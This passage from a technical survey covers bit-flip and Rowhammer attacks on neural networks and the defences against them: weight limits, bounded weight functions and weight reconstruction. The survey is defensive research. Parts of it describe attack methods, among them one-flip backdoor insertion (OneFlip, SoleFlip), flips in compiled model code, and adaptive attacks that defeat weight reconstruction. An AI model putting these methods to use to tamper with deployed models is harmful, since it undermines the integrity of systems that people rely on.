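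*One Flip Away from Chaos* (Gongye and Fei, 2024) gives the example of a layer that divides its totals by a scale factor of 134, or 10000110 in binary. Flipping the top bit turns the factor into 6, which makes every result about 22 times too large. A total of 4,020 should become 30 but becomes 670, which the layer clips to 127. In a small digit classifier, most of the layer's outputs ended up at one of the two extremes, and accuracy fell to chance.

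Gongye and Fei repeated the experiment on ImageNet by flipping the top bit of one layer's scale factor at a time. In ResNet-18, more than half of these flips reduced accuracy from 72.2 per cent to the level of guessing, as did 35 per cent of the flips in ResNet-50. Scale factors near the input were the most sensitive. Flips reduced accuracy less in layers with a shortcut connection around them, because the shortcut carries some undamaged information past the fault.

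Checking the weights would not reveal this attack, because it doesn't change them. Gongye and Fei argue that activation limits such as Ranger's would be hard to adapt to it, because the fault affects a whole layer and can make activations smaller as well as larger. They didn't test this, but the arithmetic supports their argument. If correct activations already reach 127, a value clipped to 127 can't exceed the observed maximum. If a flip raises a scale factor from 6 to 134, the outputs shrink to about 1/22 of their correct size, which no upper bound can detect. A tighter bound might catch some of the values at 127, but setting them to zero would erase much of the layer's output.

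Some processors store scale factors as 32-bit floats. A flip in the exponent could produce very large activations, which a check placed before the clipping step would be more likely to detect. Protecting the scale factors themselves would probably be simpler, since a network has so few of them. Gongye and Fei recommend error-correcting codes or, for critical systems, triple redundancy.

Biases are another weak point. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) notes that quantised image classifiers usually keep their biases as 32-bit integers. Flipping bit k of a bias also changes it by its scale factor times 2^k, but k can be as high as 31 instead of 7. Across six networks, the expected squared change in the class scores was 65 to 12,000 times larger for a flip in a typical bias than for one in a typical group of 8-bit numbers. The LeNet-5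 that Hong and colleagues tested did not have this weakness, because they converted all of its parameters to 8 bits.

Range restriction should work better here if it covers the biases directly. A flip in one of the highest bits makes a bias far larger than any correct one, so a limit on stored biases would probably detect it. A limit on activations may again fail to detect the error, because the layer first clips its output to 127, which is an ordinary value. Both points are inferred from the number formats rather than from tests.

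### Flips in compiled code

An attacker can also change the program that processes the stored numbers and leave the numbers alone. Some companies use a compiler to turn a trained network into machine code that runs without a machine learning framework. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, flipped single bits in the code of 16 such programs. On average, each program had more than 16,000 bits where flipping any one of them could ruin the network's output without crashing the program. Quantised networks had over 10,000 such bits each, so 8-bit weights offered little protection.

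The attacker needs to know the network's structure, which is often public, but not its weights. Many of the harmful bits are the same in programs that share a structure but have different weights. The researchers could therefore choose bits by studying copies they had trained themselves, and about 70 per cent of those bits also worked on the victim's program, compared with about 2 per cent of bits chosen at random.

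A bound on the weights can't detect these attacks. Whether a bound on activations could depends on what the changed instruction does, as three of the cases that Chen, Liu and colleagues analysed by hand suggest:

- One flip made the program store numbers two bytes away from their proper place. When the program read them back, some had become as large as 10^8. An activation bound would probably catch these.
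- Another flip changed a comparison so that every thread, or parallel part of the program, skipped its share of a layer's calculations. The next layer then works with whatever was already in memory, which may look quite normal.
- A third flip made all threads write their results to the same place, so most of the output was missing or wrong. Here too, the numbers can be of ordinary size.

Misplaced data caused 2 of 30 randomly chosen failures and 12 of 30 failures from flips that worked on several programs with the same structure, although the published categories for the second group add up to only 26. All of these cases came from one small network, and the expected effect of activation bounds is an inference from them. In a compiled network, the instructions that check activations are part of the same code, so an attacker could also flip a bit in the check itself.

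Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, also attacked code with a single bit flip. They report that their attack evaded all known defences, generally because those defences protect the model rather than the code that runs it.

Gongye and Fei compared code with weights by flipping each of the roughly 47,000 bits in a compiled digit classifier. About a fifth of the flips crashed the program, froze the device or removed at least 20 per cent of the accuracy. In the part of the file that held weights and biases, only 0.33 per cent of the flips had one of these effects, compared with 22 to 35 per cent in the code for the layers. However, the classifier was only 5.8 kilobytes. In a large network the weights take up nearly all of the file, so a random fault would be much less likely to hit code, though an attacker could still target it.

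### Backdoors that need one flip

An attacker can flip bits to insert a backdoor, which makes a network behave normally until the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, and then give the answer the attacker wants. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents OneFlip, which inserts a backdoor into a 32-bit floating-point network with one flip. Earlier backdoor attacks of this kind targeted quantised networks and needed between about ten and a few hundred flips.

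OneFlip changes a weight in the last layer, where each weight connects one neuron to the score of one class. In the example that Li, Meng and colleagues give, a flip in the lowest exponent bit doubles a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The trigger is designed to raise the output of the connected neuron from 0.1 to 10:

| Input | Contribution to the class score before the flip | Contribution after the flip |
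|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 |
| Image with trigger | 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 |

The flip hardly affects ordinary images, but when an image contains the trigger, it adds 7.5 to the score of the attacker's class. On four image datasets, triggers worked 99.6 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06 per cent. The attacker has to know the weights and have a few sample images.

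OneFlip avoids the flips that range restriction is best at stopping. Flipping the top exponent bit would turn a weight of 0.75 into 2.5 × 10^38, which would damage the answers for ordinary images and reveal the attack. A bound on weights could catch a change from 0.75 to 1.5 if the layer's largest correct weight is 1, but not if some correct weights are as large as 1.5.

An activation bound might weaken the trigger. If the neuron never exceeds 2 on ordinary images and has its own bound, as in FitAct, reducing larger activations to the bound would cut the contribution from 15 to 3, and setting them to zero would remove it. A single bound for the whole layer might be too loose to do either. An attacker who knew the bound could also design a trigger that keeps the activation below it and choose a weight for which that activation is enough. These are inferences from the worked example.

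Quantised networks are vulnerable to a similar attack. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) presents *SoleFlip*, which also needs only one flip. It succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time on average, with no measurable average loss of accuracy on ordinary images. A bound on weights can't detect this flip either if it hits an 8-bit weight.

### Rowhammer on real machines

Rowhammer can flip bits only in memory cells that are weak enough, and each of these cells tends to flip in one direction. The attacker has to find suitable cells and get the victim's data into them. Hong and colleagues simulated this with a database of 12 memory configurations. An attacker who could target specific bits had to hammer a median of 64 rows to find a suitable cell. The worst case was 4,679 rows, which would take about 16 minutes at their assumed 0.2 seconds per row. An attacker who couldn't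 target specific bits still damaged VGG16 in an average of 15.6 out of 25 attempts per configuration, ranging from 24 successes on the most vulnerable memory to one on the least vulnerable.

Attacks on 8-bit weights have the added difficulty of needing several flips. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore searches only among bits that can be flipped in the physical memory, and it chooses at most one per page, the small block in which a computer allocates memory.

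Chen, Liu and colleagues ran their attack on a real computer with ordinary DDR4 memory. They attacked nine compiled networks five times each and needed 1.4 flips on average to reduce accuracy to about the level of guessing. The first flip was enough in 71 per cent of the attacks, and no attack crashed the program. However, the memory was very vulnerable, with 17,366 flippable bits in the 256 megabytes they scanned.

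Flipping one exact bit is much harder in memory with few flippable bits. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* considers memory with 0.01 flippable bits per million, or about 86 per gigabyte. A 4-kilobyte page has 32,768 bit positions, so the chance that one of those 86 is at the position the attacker needs is only about 0.26 per cent. If the attacker can use any bit in the high-precision biases, the chance of flipping at least one rises to between 95 and 100 per cent. Attacks that can use many different bits are therefore more practical on such memory.

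Most large networks run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out. The A6000 refreshes its memory cells more often than a computer's main memory does, which leaves less time for hammering. According to *GPUThor* (2026), GPUHammer's bit flips reduced the accuracy of machine learning models, but GPU attacks still produced orders of magnitude fewer flips than attacks on main memory.

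*GPUThor* reports up to 23,500 times more bit flips than earlier GPU attacks. NVIDIA recommends error-correcting codes as the main defence against Rowhammer, but *GPUThor* concludes that they are not a secure defence on GPUs. Designers therefore can't assume that the codes will stop the flips that range restriction misses.

The attacker usually has to run a program on the same machine as the network, and several of these attacks also require the network's exact weights. In August 2025, *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* (Johnivan, 2025) reported that nobody had yet seen OneFlip used outside research.

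## Limiting weights during training and loading

Limiting weights during training can protect an 8-bit network even when faulty weights can't be detected. A flipped bit in such a network usually leaves a weight of ordinary size, so the protection has to come from making the network depend less on any single weight. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) did this by keeping every weight between −w_max and w_max throughout training. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to attackers who choose which bits to flip.

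Neither version repairs faulty weights, unlike methods that use group averages during inference. *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) presents a method that passes each stored weight through a bounded function when the network loads it, but this doesn't repair faulty weights either.

### Faults from low voltage

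The original aim was to save energy by lowering the supply voltage of a chip's weight memory. Below a certain voltage, some memory cells fail, and the fault rate rises exponentially as the voltage falls further. At a fault rate of 1 per cent, the memory uses roughly 30 per cent less energy than at the lowest voltage without faults.

A bit error rate of 1 per cent is more than 300 times the highest rate in the FitAct experiments. The main test network, SimpleNet, has 5.5 million 8-bit weights, so about 440,000 bits are wrong at this rate. The usual error-correcting code can't correct all of them, because 13.5 per cent of 64-bit words contain two or more errors.

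Stutz and colleagues report the test error, the share of test images the network gets wrong, averaged over 50 random fault patterns. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for SimpleNet on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives an error of 90 per cent.

### Why smaller weights alone don't help

Before each training step, the method clips every weight to the range from −w_max to w_max. It then quantises the weights over the range they occupy, from −q_max to q_max, so the scale factor for 8-bit weights is q_max/127. Flipping the top bit changes the code by 128 and so moves the weight by 128/127 × q_max, or about q_max. Since q_max can't exceed w_max, the flip moves the weight by at most about w_max. Lowering w_max therefore reduces the largest possible error.

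However, the error stays the same size relative to the weights. In a layer with weights within ±0.5, flipping the top bit changes a weight of 0.02 to −0.48. Dividing all the weights by five reduces the range to ±0.1 and the weight to 0.004, and the same flip changes it to −0.097. The error is a fifth as large but still about 25 times the size of the weight before the flip. Rescaling usually leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, so it doesn't make the network more robust.

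### Spreading the work over more weights

Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit to how the limit interacts with the training loss. Image classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is low only when the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1. For that, the correct class must score well above the others. With ten classes, a correct score 2 points above all the others gives a probability of about 45 per cent, and a gap of 8 points gives 99.7 per cent. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart even after the network classifies an image correctly.

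A network with small weights can produce large gaps only by using many of them. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and must output 2. It needs at least four nonzero weights if the weight limit is 0.5, and at least 20 if the limit is 0.1. If 1 per cent of the weights' top bits flip, about ten weights change by roughly the limit. When those errors have random signs, their sum is typically about 3.2 times the limit, which is 1.6 for the higher limit and 0.32 for the lower one. The correct output is 2 with either limit, so the lower limit here reduces the error relative to the output.

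The trained weights fit this explanation. Networks with a weight limit had fewer weights at zero and more that were large relative to the maximum. Two experiments tested the explanation further.

Stutz and colleagues compared training under a weight limit with simply shrinking the weights after training. They used networks whose predictions don't depend on the overall scale of the weights. At a fault rate of 1 per cent, a network trained without a limit had a test error of 35.25 per cent. Shrinking its weights to the range of a network trained with w_max = 0.25 left the error at 35.28 per cent, while the network trained with that limit had an error of 16.09 per cent. The smaller range alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

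The other experiment used label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 90 per cent instead of 100. This weakens the pressure for large gaps, so it should also weaken the protection. The table gives the test error at a fault rate of 1 per cent:

| w_max | Ordinary training | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 13.08% | 29.40% |
| 0.1 | 8.93% | 10.59% |
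| 0.05 | 7.18% | 7.30% |

The large difference at 0.15 supports the explanation but doesn't rule out another cause. Label smoothing also leaves smaller gaps between the class scores, so a smaller error can change the predicted class, however many weights contribute to the scores. The difference almost disappears at 0.05, perhaps because even 90 per cent confidence then requires a great many weights.

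### The cost in accuracy

A lower limit makes the network less accurate when there are no faults:

| w_max | Test error without faults | At a fault rate of 0.1% | At a fault rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.32% | 5.54% | 32.05% |
| 0.15 | 4.42% | 5.31% | 13.08% |
| 0.1 | 4.82% | 5.58% | 8.93% |
| 0.05 | 5.44% | 5.90% | 7.18% |
| 0.025 | 7.10% | 7.40% | 8.18% |

The paper's text gives 13.18 per cent for w_max = 0.15 at the highest fault rate, but its tables give 13.08. By either figure, this limit removes more than half of the errors, with a loss of 0.1 percentage points. The best limit depends on the expected fault rate. At a fault rate of 0.1 per cent, limits of 0.05 and below do more harm than good. With a limit of 0.025, the weights are too small for the network to reach high confidence, and it does worse than with 0.05 even at a fault rate of 1 per cent.

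These networks used quantised weights during training, which lets them adapt to the rounding. The limit also works when training uses floating point and quantisation comes afterwards. In that case, w_max = 0.1 reduced the test error at a fault rate of 1 per cent from 30.58 to 9.80 per cent, but raised the error without faults from 4.27 to 5.32 per cent.

The results also depend on how the network normalises its activations. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales activations with averages recorded during training. Stutz and colleagues used group normalisation, which calculates new averages for each image. At a fault rate of 0.5 per cent and without a limit on the weights, the test error was 11.28 per cent with group normalisation and 52.52 per cent with batch normalisation. They suspect that the recorded averages no longer fit once faults have shifted the activations.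 In support of this, batch normalisation's error fell to 9.63 per cent when they used averages from the test images instead.

A limit of 0.1 helped in both cases, but at a fault rate of 1 per cent the error was still 18.32 per cent with batch normalisation, compared with 8.93 per cent with group normalisation. Adding a limit to a standard network may therefore give much less protection than the table suggests.

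### A separate limit for each layer

A single limit affects layers unequally, because the first convolutional layer and the last layer usually have much larger weights than the others. Stutz and colleagues therefore trained a network without a limit, compared the largest weight in each layer with the largest in the whole network, and used the ratio κ to set a limit for each layer:

w_max,layer = max(0.2, κ) × w_max

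Suppose w_max is 0.2 and the largest weight in the network without limits is 2. A layer with a maximum of 0.5 has a κ of 0.25 and gets a limit of 0.05. A layer with a maximum of 0.1 has a κ of 0.05, which is below the minimum factor of 0.2, so the method uses 0.2 instead and the limit is 0.04. The method sets the limits for weights and biases separately.

Separate limits with w_max = 0.2 gave a lower test error than a single limit of 0.05, both without faults (4.71 against 5.44 per cent) and at a fault rate of 1 per cent (6.53 against 7.18 per cent).

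### Small changes to quantisation

All the results above also rely on a way of quantising weights that Stutz and colleagues call robust quantisation. They arrived at it by changing one detail at a time in a network without a weight limit:

| Quantisation | Test error without faults | At a fault rate of 0.05% | At a fault rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
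| One range per layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
| Range from each layer's lowest to highest weight | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| The same, with unsigned codes | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| The same, with rounding | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

Giving each layer its own range makes the largest difference. If the whole network shares one range, a bit flip in a layer of small weights can produce a value as large as the largest weight in the network.

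Matching the range to each layer's lowest and highest weights makes the steps between codes smaller, but it increased the errors at first. Stutz and colleagues think this happened because the code's sign bit no longer matches the weight's sign. Switching to codes from 0 to 255 did help at the higher fault rate. The mismatch may not be the whole explanation, since flipping the top bit moves a weight by about half the range under either encoding.

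The last change replaces truncation, which turns 4.9 into 4, with rounding. A network can learn to compensate for truncation during training, so truncation barely affects accuracy without faults, but it makes faults more damaging. The effect is far larger with 4-bit weights. With w_max = 0.1 and a fault rate of 0.5 per cent, rounding reduced the test error from 90.36 to 7.71 per cent.

### Training with random flips

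A network can also be trained with bit flips. In random bit error training, each step calculates one gradient with the correct weights and another with random bits of those weights flipped, then uses both gradients to update the correct weights. The flips start only after the loss has fallen below a set value, because the network may fail to learn if they start at the beginning of training.

| Training | Test error without faults | At a fault rate of 1% | At a fault rate of 1.5% |
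|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.32% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| w_max = 0.1 | 4.82% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| w_max = 0.1 and random flips | 4.90% | 7.41% | 8.65% |

When training combines a weight limit with random bit flips, the limit provides most of the protection. With a very loose limit of 1, training on random flips gave an error of 14.90 per cent at a fault rate of 1 per cent and raised the error without faults to 7.38 per cent. Random flips helped more for ResNet-50. At a fault rate of 1.5 per cent, its test error was 90.98 per cent without a limit, 36.39 per cent with w_max = 0.1, and 11.27 per cent with both that limit and random flips.

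The bit flips used in training have to change from step to step. Earlier researchers had measured which cells fail in a particular chip and trained on that fixed pattern. When Stutz and colleagues did this at a fault rate of 2.5 per cent, with w_max = 0.15, the network had a test error of 7.41 per cent on the pattern it was trained on and 61.59 per cent on others. Without the weight limit, the error on the training pattern rose from 7.87 to 14.14 per cent when they lowered the fault rate to 1 per cent, although the network had been trained with all the remaining faults.

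Networks trained on random flips also tolerated fault patterns from real chips. In one chip, the faults lined up in columns, which can affect the top bits of many weights at once. On this chip, at a fault rate of about 1 per cent, a network without a limit had an error of 74 per cent. A limit of 0.05 reduced this to 10.02 per cent, and adding random flips during training reduced it to 9 per cent.

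Training with random flips takes about three times as long, but neither method slows the finished network. Both methods protect mainly against faults in weights. In the 2021 tests, flipping 0.5 per cent of the bits in the stored activations gave an error of 21.58 per cent with separate limits based on w_max = 0.25, and 27.36 per cent with the tighter w_max = 0.1. Stutz and colleagues reduced such errors by also flipping activation bits during training, but training on flips in weights, inputs and activations together raised the error without faults to 9.16 per cent.

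### Hundreds of chosen flips

The weight limit also made the network harder to attack. Stutz and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the weights, the gradients and the number format and can flip a fixed number of bits, at most one per weight. This attacker can choose any bit in any weight, and is therefore stronger than one who has to find suitable memory cells with Rowhammer.

The Bit-Flip Attack searches for harmful bits step by step. The new attack instead moves all the weights in the direction that raises the loss and quantises them. It then keeps only the largest changes, up to the permitted number, reduces each to a single flip, and repeats the process for 100 rounds. Another version tries to make the network give the same label to every image. The researchers ran 80 attempts with different settings, some of which attacked only the first or last layer, and reported the worst result:

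| Training | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| w_max = 0.05 | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| w_max = 0.05 and random flips | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| w_max = 0.05 and chosen flips | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

Without an attack, all four networks had errors of about 5 per cent. The networks trained with a weight limit and either random or chosen flips still classified about 85 per cent of the images correctly after 160 chosen flips, but they were close to useless after 640. Chosen flips remained far more harmful than random ones. The network trained on random flips had an error of 7.58 per cent at a fault rate of 2 per cent, when about 880,000 of its bits were wrong, but 33.86 per cent after 320 chosen flips.

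The last row shows adversarial bit error training, which replaces the random flips with 160 flips chosen by a ten-round version of the attack. It did clearly better than training on random flips against 320 flips, but slightly worse against 160 and 480. Training on more than 160 chosen flips didn't help because it made learning too difficult.

The benefit varied with the task. On handwritten digits, the network trained on chosen flips had an error of 41.66 per cent after 240 flips, compared with 81.16 per cent for the network trained on random flips. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, training on chosen flips reduced the error after 160 flips to 61.06 per cent, from 82.94 per cent with a limit alone. After 240 flips, however, every version of that network misclassified more than 96 per cent of the images.

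Testing with only one attack variant can badly overestimate a network's protection. With 320 flips, the variant that raised the loss by changing weights anywhere in the unprotected network produced an error of only 8.54 per cent, while the variant that aimed for a single label produced 91.18 per cent. Against the network with a limit of 0.05, the Bit-Flip Attack reached an error of 24.96 per cent, and the new attack reached 60.76 per cent by concentrating on the first layer. The published figures may still be too optimistic, because the search often gets stuck and a better one could find more harmful flips.

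Stutz and colleagues also quantised the biases to 8 bits and left the scale factors alone, so their tests don't cover attacks on 32-bit biases or on scale factors. Batch normalisation was again a weakness. The Bit-Flip Attack raised the error of a batch-normalised network with w_max = 0.05 to 89.48 per cent with only 160 flips, compared with 14.84 per cent with group normalisation.

### Passing stored weights through a bounded function

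Fuengfusin and Tamukoh place no limit on the stored weights. During training, each layer applies a function τ to its weights W before using them:

a_i = σ(τ(W_i) a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i is the output of layer i, b_i its biases and σ its activation function. The device stores W and applies τ each time it reads the weights, so τ also limits any fault in memory. The network has trained with τ, so applying it doesn't reduce accuracy.

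They tried four functions. Tanh(w), tanh(0.5w) and softsign (w/(1 + |w|)) keep weights between −1 and 1, and arctan keeps them between about −1.57 and 1.57. If a flip in the top exponent bit turns a 32-bit weight of 0.05 into 1.7 × 10^37, tanh(w) returns 1 instead of 0.04996. The result is still 20 times too large, but the other weights still affect the sum.

They also tested an 8-bit format with one sign bit, two integer bits and five fraction bits, which covers −4 to 3.97 in steps of 1/32. Here a weight of 0.0625 has the code 00000010, and flipping one of its three highest bits has these effects:

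| Flipped bit | Stored weight | After tanh | After softsign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0625 | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Sign bit, worth −4 | −3.9375 | −0.999 | −0.797 |
| Integer bit worth 2 | 2.0625 | 0.968 | 0.673 |
| Integer bit worth 1 | 1.0625 | 0.787 | 0.515 |

Tanh reduces the error caused by a flipped sign bit from 4 to about 1.06, and softsign reduces it to about 0.86. Softsign approaches its limits more slowly, so it shrinks moderately large weights more than tanh does.

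### Results for floating-point and 8-bit weights

The table gives accuracy, not error, at a fault rate of 10^−5. Each row gives results for the function that kept the most accuracy under faults. On ImageNet, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh tested only tanh.

| Network and images | Format | Function | Unprotected, no faults | Unprotected, with faults | Protected, no faults | Protected, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
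| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 32-bit float | Softsign | 92.34% | 38.61% | 92.50% | 90.64% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | Softsign | 91.08% | 60.12% | 91.21% | 89.68% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 32-bit float | Tanh | 68.77% | 19.37% | 68.65% | 66.10% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 8-bit | Softsign | 65.92% | 37.47% | 66.04% | 63.80% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 32-bit float | Tanh | 69.76% | 0.10% | 70.33% | 67.26% |
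| ResNet18, ImageNet | 8-bit | Tanh | 66.87% | 48.04% | 67.05% | 62.58% |

Results for 16-bit floats were close to those for 32-bit floats. Unprotected ResNet18 failed in every run because an average of 117 top exponent bits flipped each time among its roughly 11.7 million weights. ResNet20 is far smaller, so some of its runs probably had few or no such flips. That would explain why its accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 37 points.

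Accuracy under faults depended on the choice of function. With 32-bit floats on CIFAR-10, it was 80.68 per cent with tanh(0.5w) and 83.45 per cent with arctan, about 7 to 10 points below softsign. At a fault rate of 10^−4, none of the four functions worked on CIFAR-10, and ResNet18 with tanh lost more than half of its accuracy on ImageNet.

The networks that Stutz and colleagues trained with a limit withstood a fault rate of 10^−2. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the size of the errors that bit flips can still cause probably explains much of the gap. A limit of 0.1 keeps a faulty weight much closer to normal weights of a few hundredths than a function that allows values up to 1.

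For 8-bit weights, the fixed range of ±4 causes much of the damage. Scaling the codes to each layer's own range would probably protect the network more than any of the four functions. With this scaling and no weight limit, SimpleNet's test error rose only from 4.36 to 4.82 per cent at a fault rate of 10^−4, ten times the rate in the table above. The functions would also add little to a tightly scaled format. For example, if a flip changes a weight from 0.02 to −0.48, tanh returns −0.45, which is almost as far from the correct value.

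Fuengfusin and Tamukoh compared their method only with unprotected networks. They didn't test whether capping each weight at its layer's largest correct value would work as well for floating-point numbers. Capping would limit errors more tightly than tanh whenever that value is below 1. Tanh also can't repair "not a number" (NaN) values. A flip in the top exponent bit turns most weights between 1 and 2 into NaN, though few weights are that large.

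Adapting an existing network to tanh takes little training. The ResNet18 in these tests started from publicly available weights and needed only five passes through the training images. The researchers couldn't adapt it to softsign and suspect numerical instability. Softsign may also have failed because it changes the original weights more. It turns 0.5 into 0.33, while tanh turns it into 0.46.

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh argue that their method needs less computation than limiting activations when a network serves many users, because the number of weights stays the same while the number of activations grows with every input. They published no timings. The reduction in computation depends on loading the weights once and reusing the function's output for many inputs, and the method does not correct faults that hit that output after the function has run.

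## Weight reconstruction against bit-flip attacks

Weight reconstruction recalculates a network's weights during inference, so that a bit flip causes a smaller change in the affected weight or has its effect spread across other weights. Jingtao Li and six colleagues proposed it in *Defending Bit-Flip Attack through DNN Weight Reconstruction*, presented at the DAC conference in July 2020. Three of them, Rakin, He and Fan, had published the Bit-Flip Attack the year before.

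Comparing a weight with a small group of weights stored next to it can reveal errors that a bound for the whole layer misses. For example, a flip that changes an 8-bit weight from 0.02 to −0.48 may stay within the layer's bound, but −0.48 is far outside the range of the neighbouring weights if they all lie between −0.02 and 0.04.

### A group of four weights

A simplified rule shows how averaging, clipping and quantising can limit or spread an error. It is an illustration, not the published algorithm. The rule divides the weights into groups of G and calculates each group's mean m. It then rebuilds every weight from the mean and the weight's distance from it:

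m = (w_1 + … + w_G) / G

ŵ_i = m + q × round(clip(w_i − m, −c, c) / q)

Here w_i is the stored weight and ŵ_i is the rebuilt one. The function clip limits the distance to the range from −c to c, and the rest of the formula rounds it to a multiple of q.

Suppose a group holds the codes 5, 9, −3 and 1, with c = 6 and q = 3. The mean is 3, and the distances from it are 2, 6, −6 and −2. Rounding them to multiples of 3 gives 3, 6, −6 and −3, so the rebuilt codes are 6, 9, −3 and 0. The first and last codes have each changed by one step, even without a fault.

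Flipping the top bit of the first weight turns 5 into −123. The result then depends on whether the device stored the correct mean in advance or calculates the mean at each inference from the weights in memory, including the faulty one.

| Weight | Correct code | After the flip | Rebuilt with a stored mean | Rebuilt with a recalculated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −123 | −3 | −35 |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 9 | −23 |
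| Third | −3 | −3 | −3 | −23 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 0 | −23 |
| Sum | 12 | −116 | 3 | −104 |

A stored mean of 3 keeps the faulty weight within 6 steps of 3, which reduces its error from 128 steps to 8. If the mean is recalculated after the fault, it drops to −29, and reconstruction lowers the other three weights too. The largest error is then 40 steps, and all four weights are wrong instead of one.

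Spreading an error over four weights helps only if their inputs differ. If all four inputs are 1, the neuron adds up the weights, and its sum is still wrong by 116, compared with 128 without spreading. If the inputs vary independently around zero, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the sum is about half as large as it would be without spreading. Inputs from a ReLU layer are never negative, so the errors cancel less.

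### Choosing the group size

A larger group makes a recalculated mean more reliable. In a group of 64 weights, the same flip lowers the mean only from 3 to 1. Without rounding, the rule would rebuild the faulty weight as −5, an error of 10 steps instead of 40, and leave most of the other weights unchanged.

But a larger group is also more likely to contain a correct weight that differs greatly from the rest. If the group with a mean of 3 includes a correct weight of 60, a limit of 6 steps reduces it to 9. Raising the limit, c, to 57 would preserve that weight, but a faulty weight could then lie up to 57 steps from the mean. Activation bounds involve the same trade-off between preserving correct values and limiting faulty ones.

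Storing the mean avoids a drifting average but takes up memory. One extra byte for every four 8-bit weights adds 25 per cent, while one for every 64 adds 1.6 per cent. An attacker can also flip bits in the stored means. If the top bit of the mean in the example flips, 3 becomes −125, and the rule rebuilds all four weights as −119. The sum is then wrong by 488, almost four times the error that the original flip causes with no defence. A device using this version would need to protect the means separately, for example with an error-correcting code.

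Rounding can erase small faults. If the lowest bit of 9 flips, the weight becomes 8, its distance from the stored mean is 5, and rounding restores it to 9. A fault that crosses a rounding boundary grows. If 5 becomes 4, its distance from the mean falls from 2 to 1, and the rebuilt weight drops from 6 to 3.

*DNN-Defender* (2023) describes software defences such as weight reconstruction as requiring computationally intensive training or reducing performance. Other later work also counts reconstruction among the defences with drawbacks.

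### An attack built around the limits of memory

In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) tested reconstruction against their own attack, which inserts a backdoor into an 8-bit network. This test goes beyond the defence's original purpose of restoring accuracy after an attack that makes a network useless, because a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged.

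The attacker knows the weights and has a few images that were not in the training data, 128 of them in these experiments. The search looks for changes to the weights, Δθ, and a trigger pattern, Δx, using this loss:

F = Σ [(1 − α) × ℓ(f(x, θ + Δθ), y) + α × ℓ(f(x + Δx, θ + Δθ), t)]

In this formula, f is the network, θ its original weights and ℓ the loss for one image. The first term is low when the network gives ordinary images x their correct labels y. The second is low when the network gives images with the trigger the attacker's chosen label t. The researchers set α to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. The trigger was a 10 × 10 pixel square in the corner of a 32 × 32 image.

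Rowhammer can't produce every change that this search might suggest. Tol and colleagues found 34 weak cells among the 32,768 bits of one page, and estimated the attacker's chances by assuming that every page had the same number. In 128 megabytes of memory, an attacker would almost certainly find a page with a weak cell at one required position. The chance of finding a page with weak cells at two required positions would be 3 per cent, and at three it would be 0.003 per cent. The 128 megabytes they scanned held only about 12 weak cells per page on average, so the last two chances are even smaller. The search therefore allows only one flip per page, as *DeepHammer* does.

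The search meets this limit by dividing the weights into groups of whole pages, one group per flip. In each group, it selects the weight with the largest gradient and adjusts it to reduce the loss. After every 100 rounds, it reduces each adjustment to a single bit. For example, if an adjustment would change 1101 to 1010, the last three bits differ, so the search flips only the highest of those and gets 1001. The loss jumps after such a step, but further rounds bring it down again.

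Accounting for the limit on flips per page during the search made the attack much more effective. An earlier backdoor attack, Targeted Bit Trojan, needed 210 flips in a ResNet32 trained on CIFAR-10, all on the same page. When Tol and colleagues kept only the one flip that the memory could produce, the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label fell from 89.66 to 8.42 per cent. Their own attack used 95 flips on separate pages, and its success rate fell only from 91.46 to 89.58 per cent.

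### Reconstruction on ResNet32

The researchers then attacked a ResNet32 protected by weight reconstruction, using code published by the defence's developers. They first assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the defence and plans the flips for an unprotected network. They then repeated the search on the protected network, as an adaptive attacker would. They also tested piecewise weight clustering, a training method that uses a penalty to push the weights into two clusters.

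| Defence | How the attacker chose the flips | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On the unprotected network | 91.46% | 91.77% |
| Weight reconstruction | On the unprotected network | 32.89% | 91.02% |
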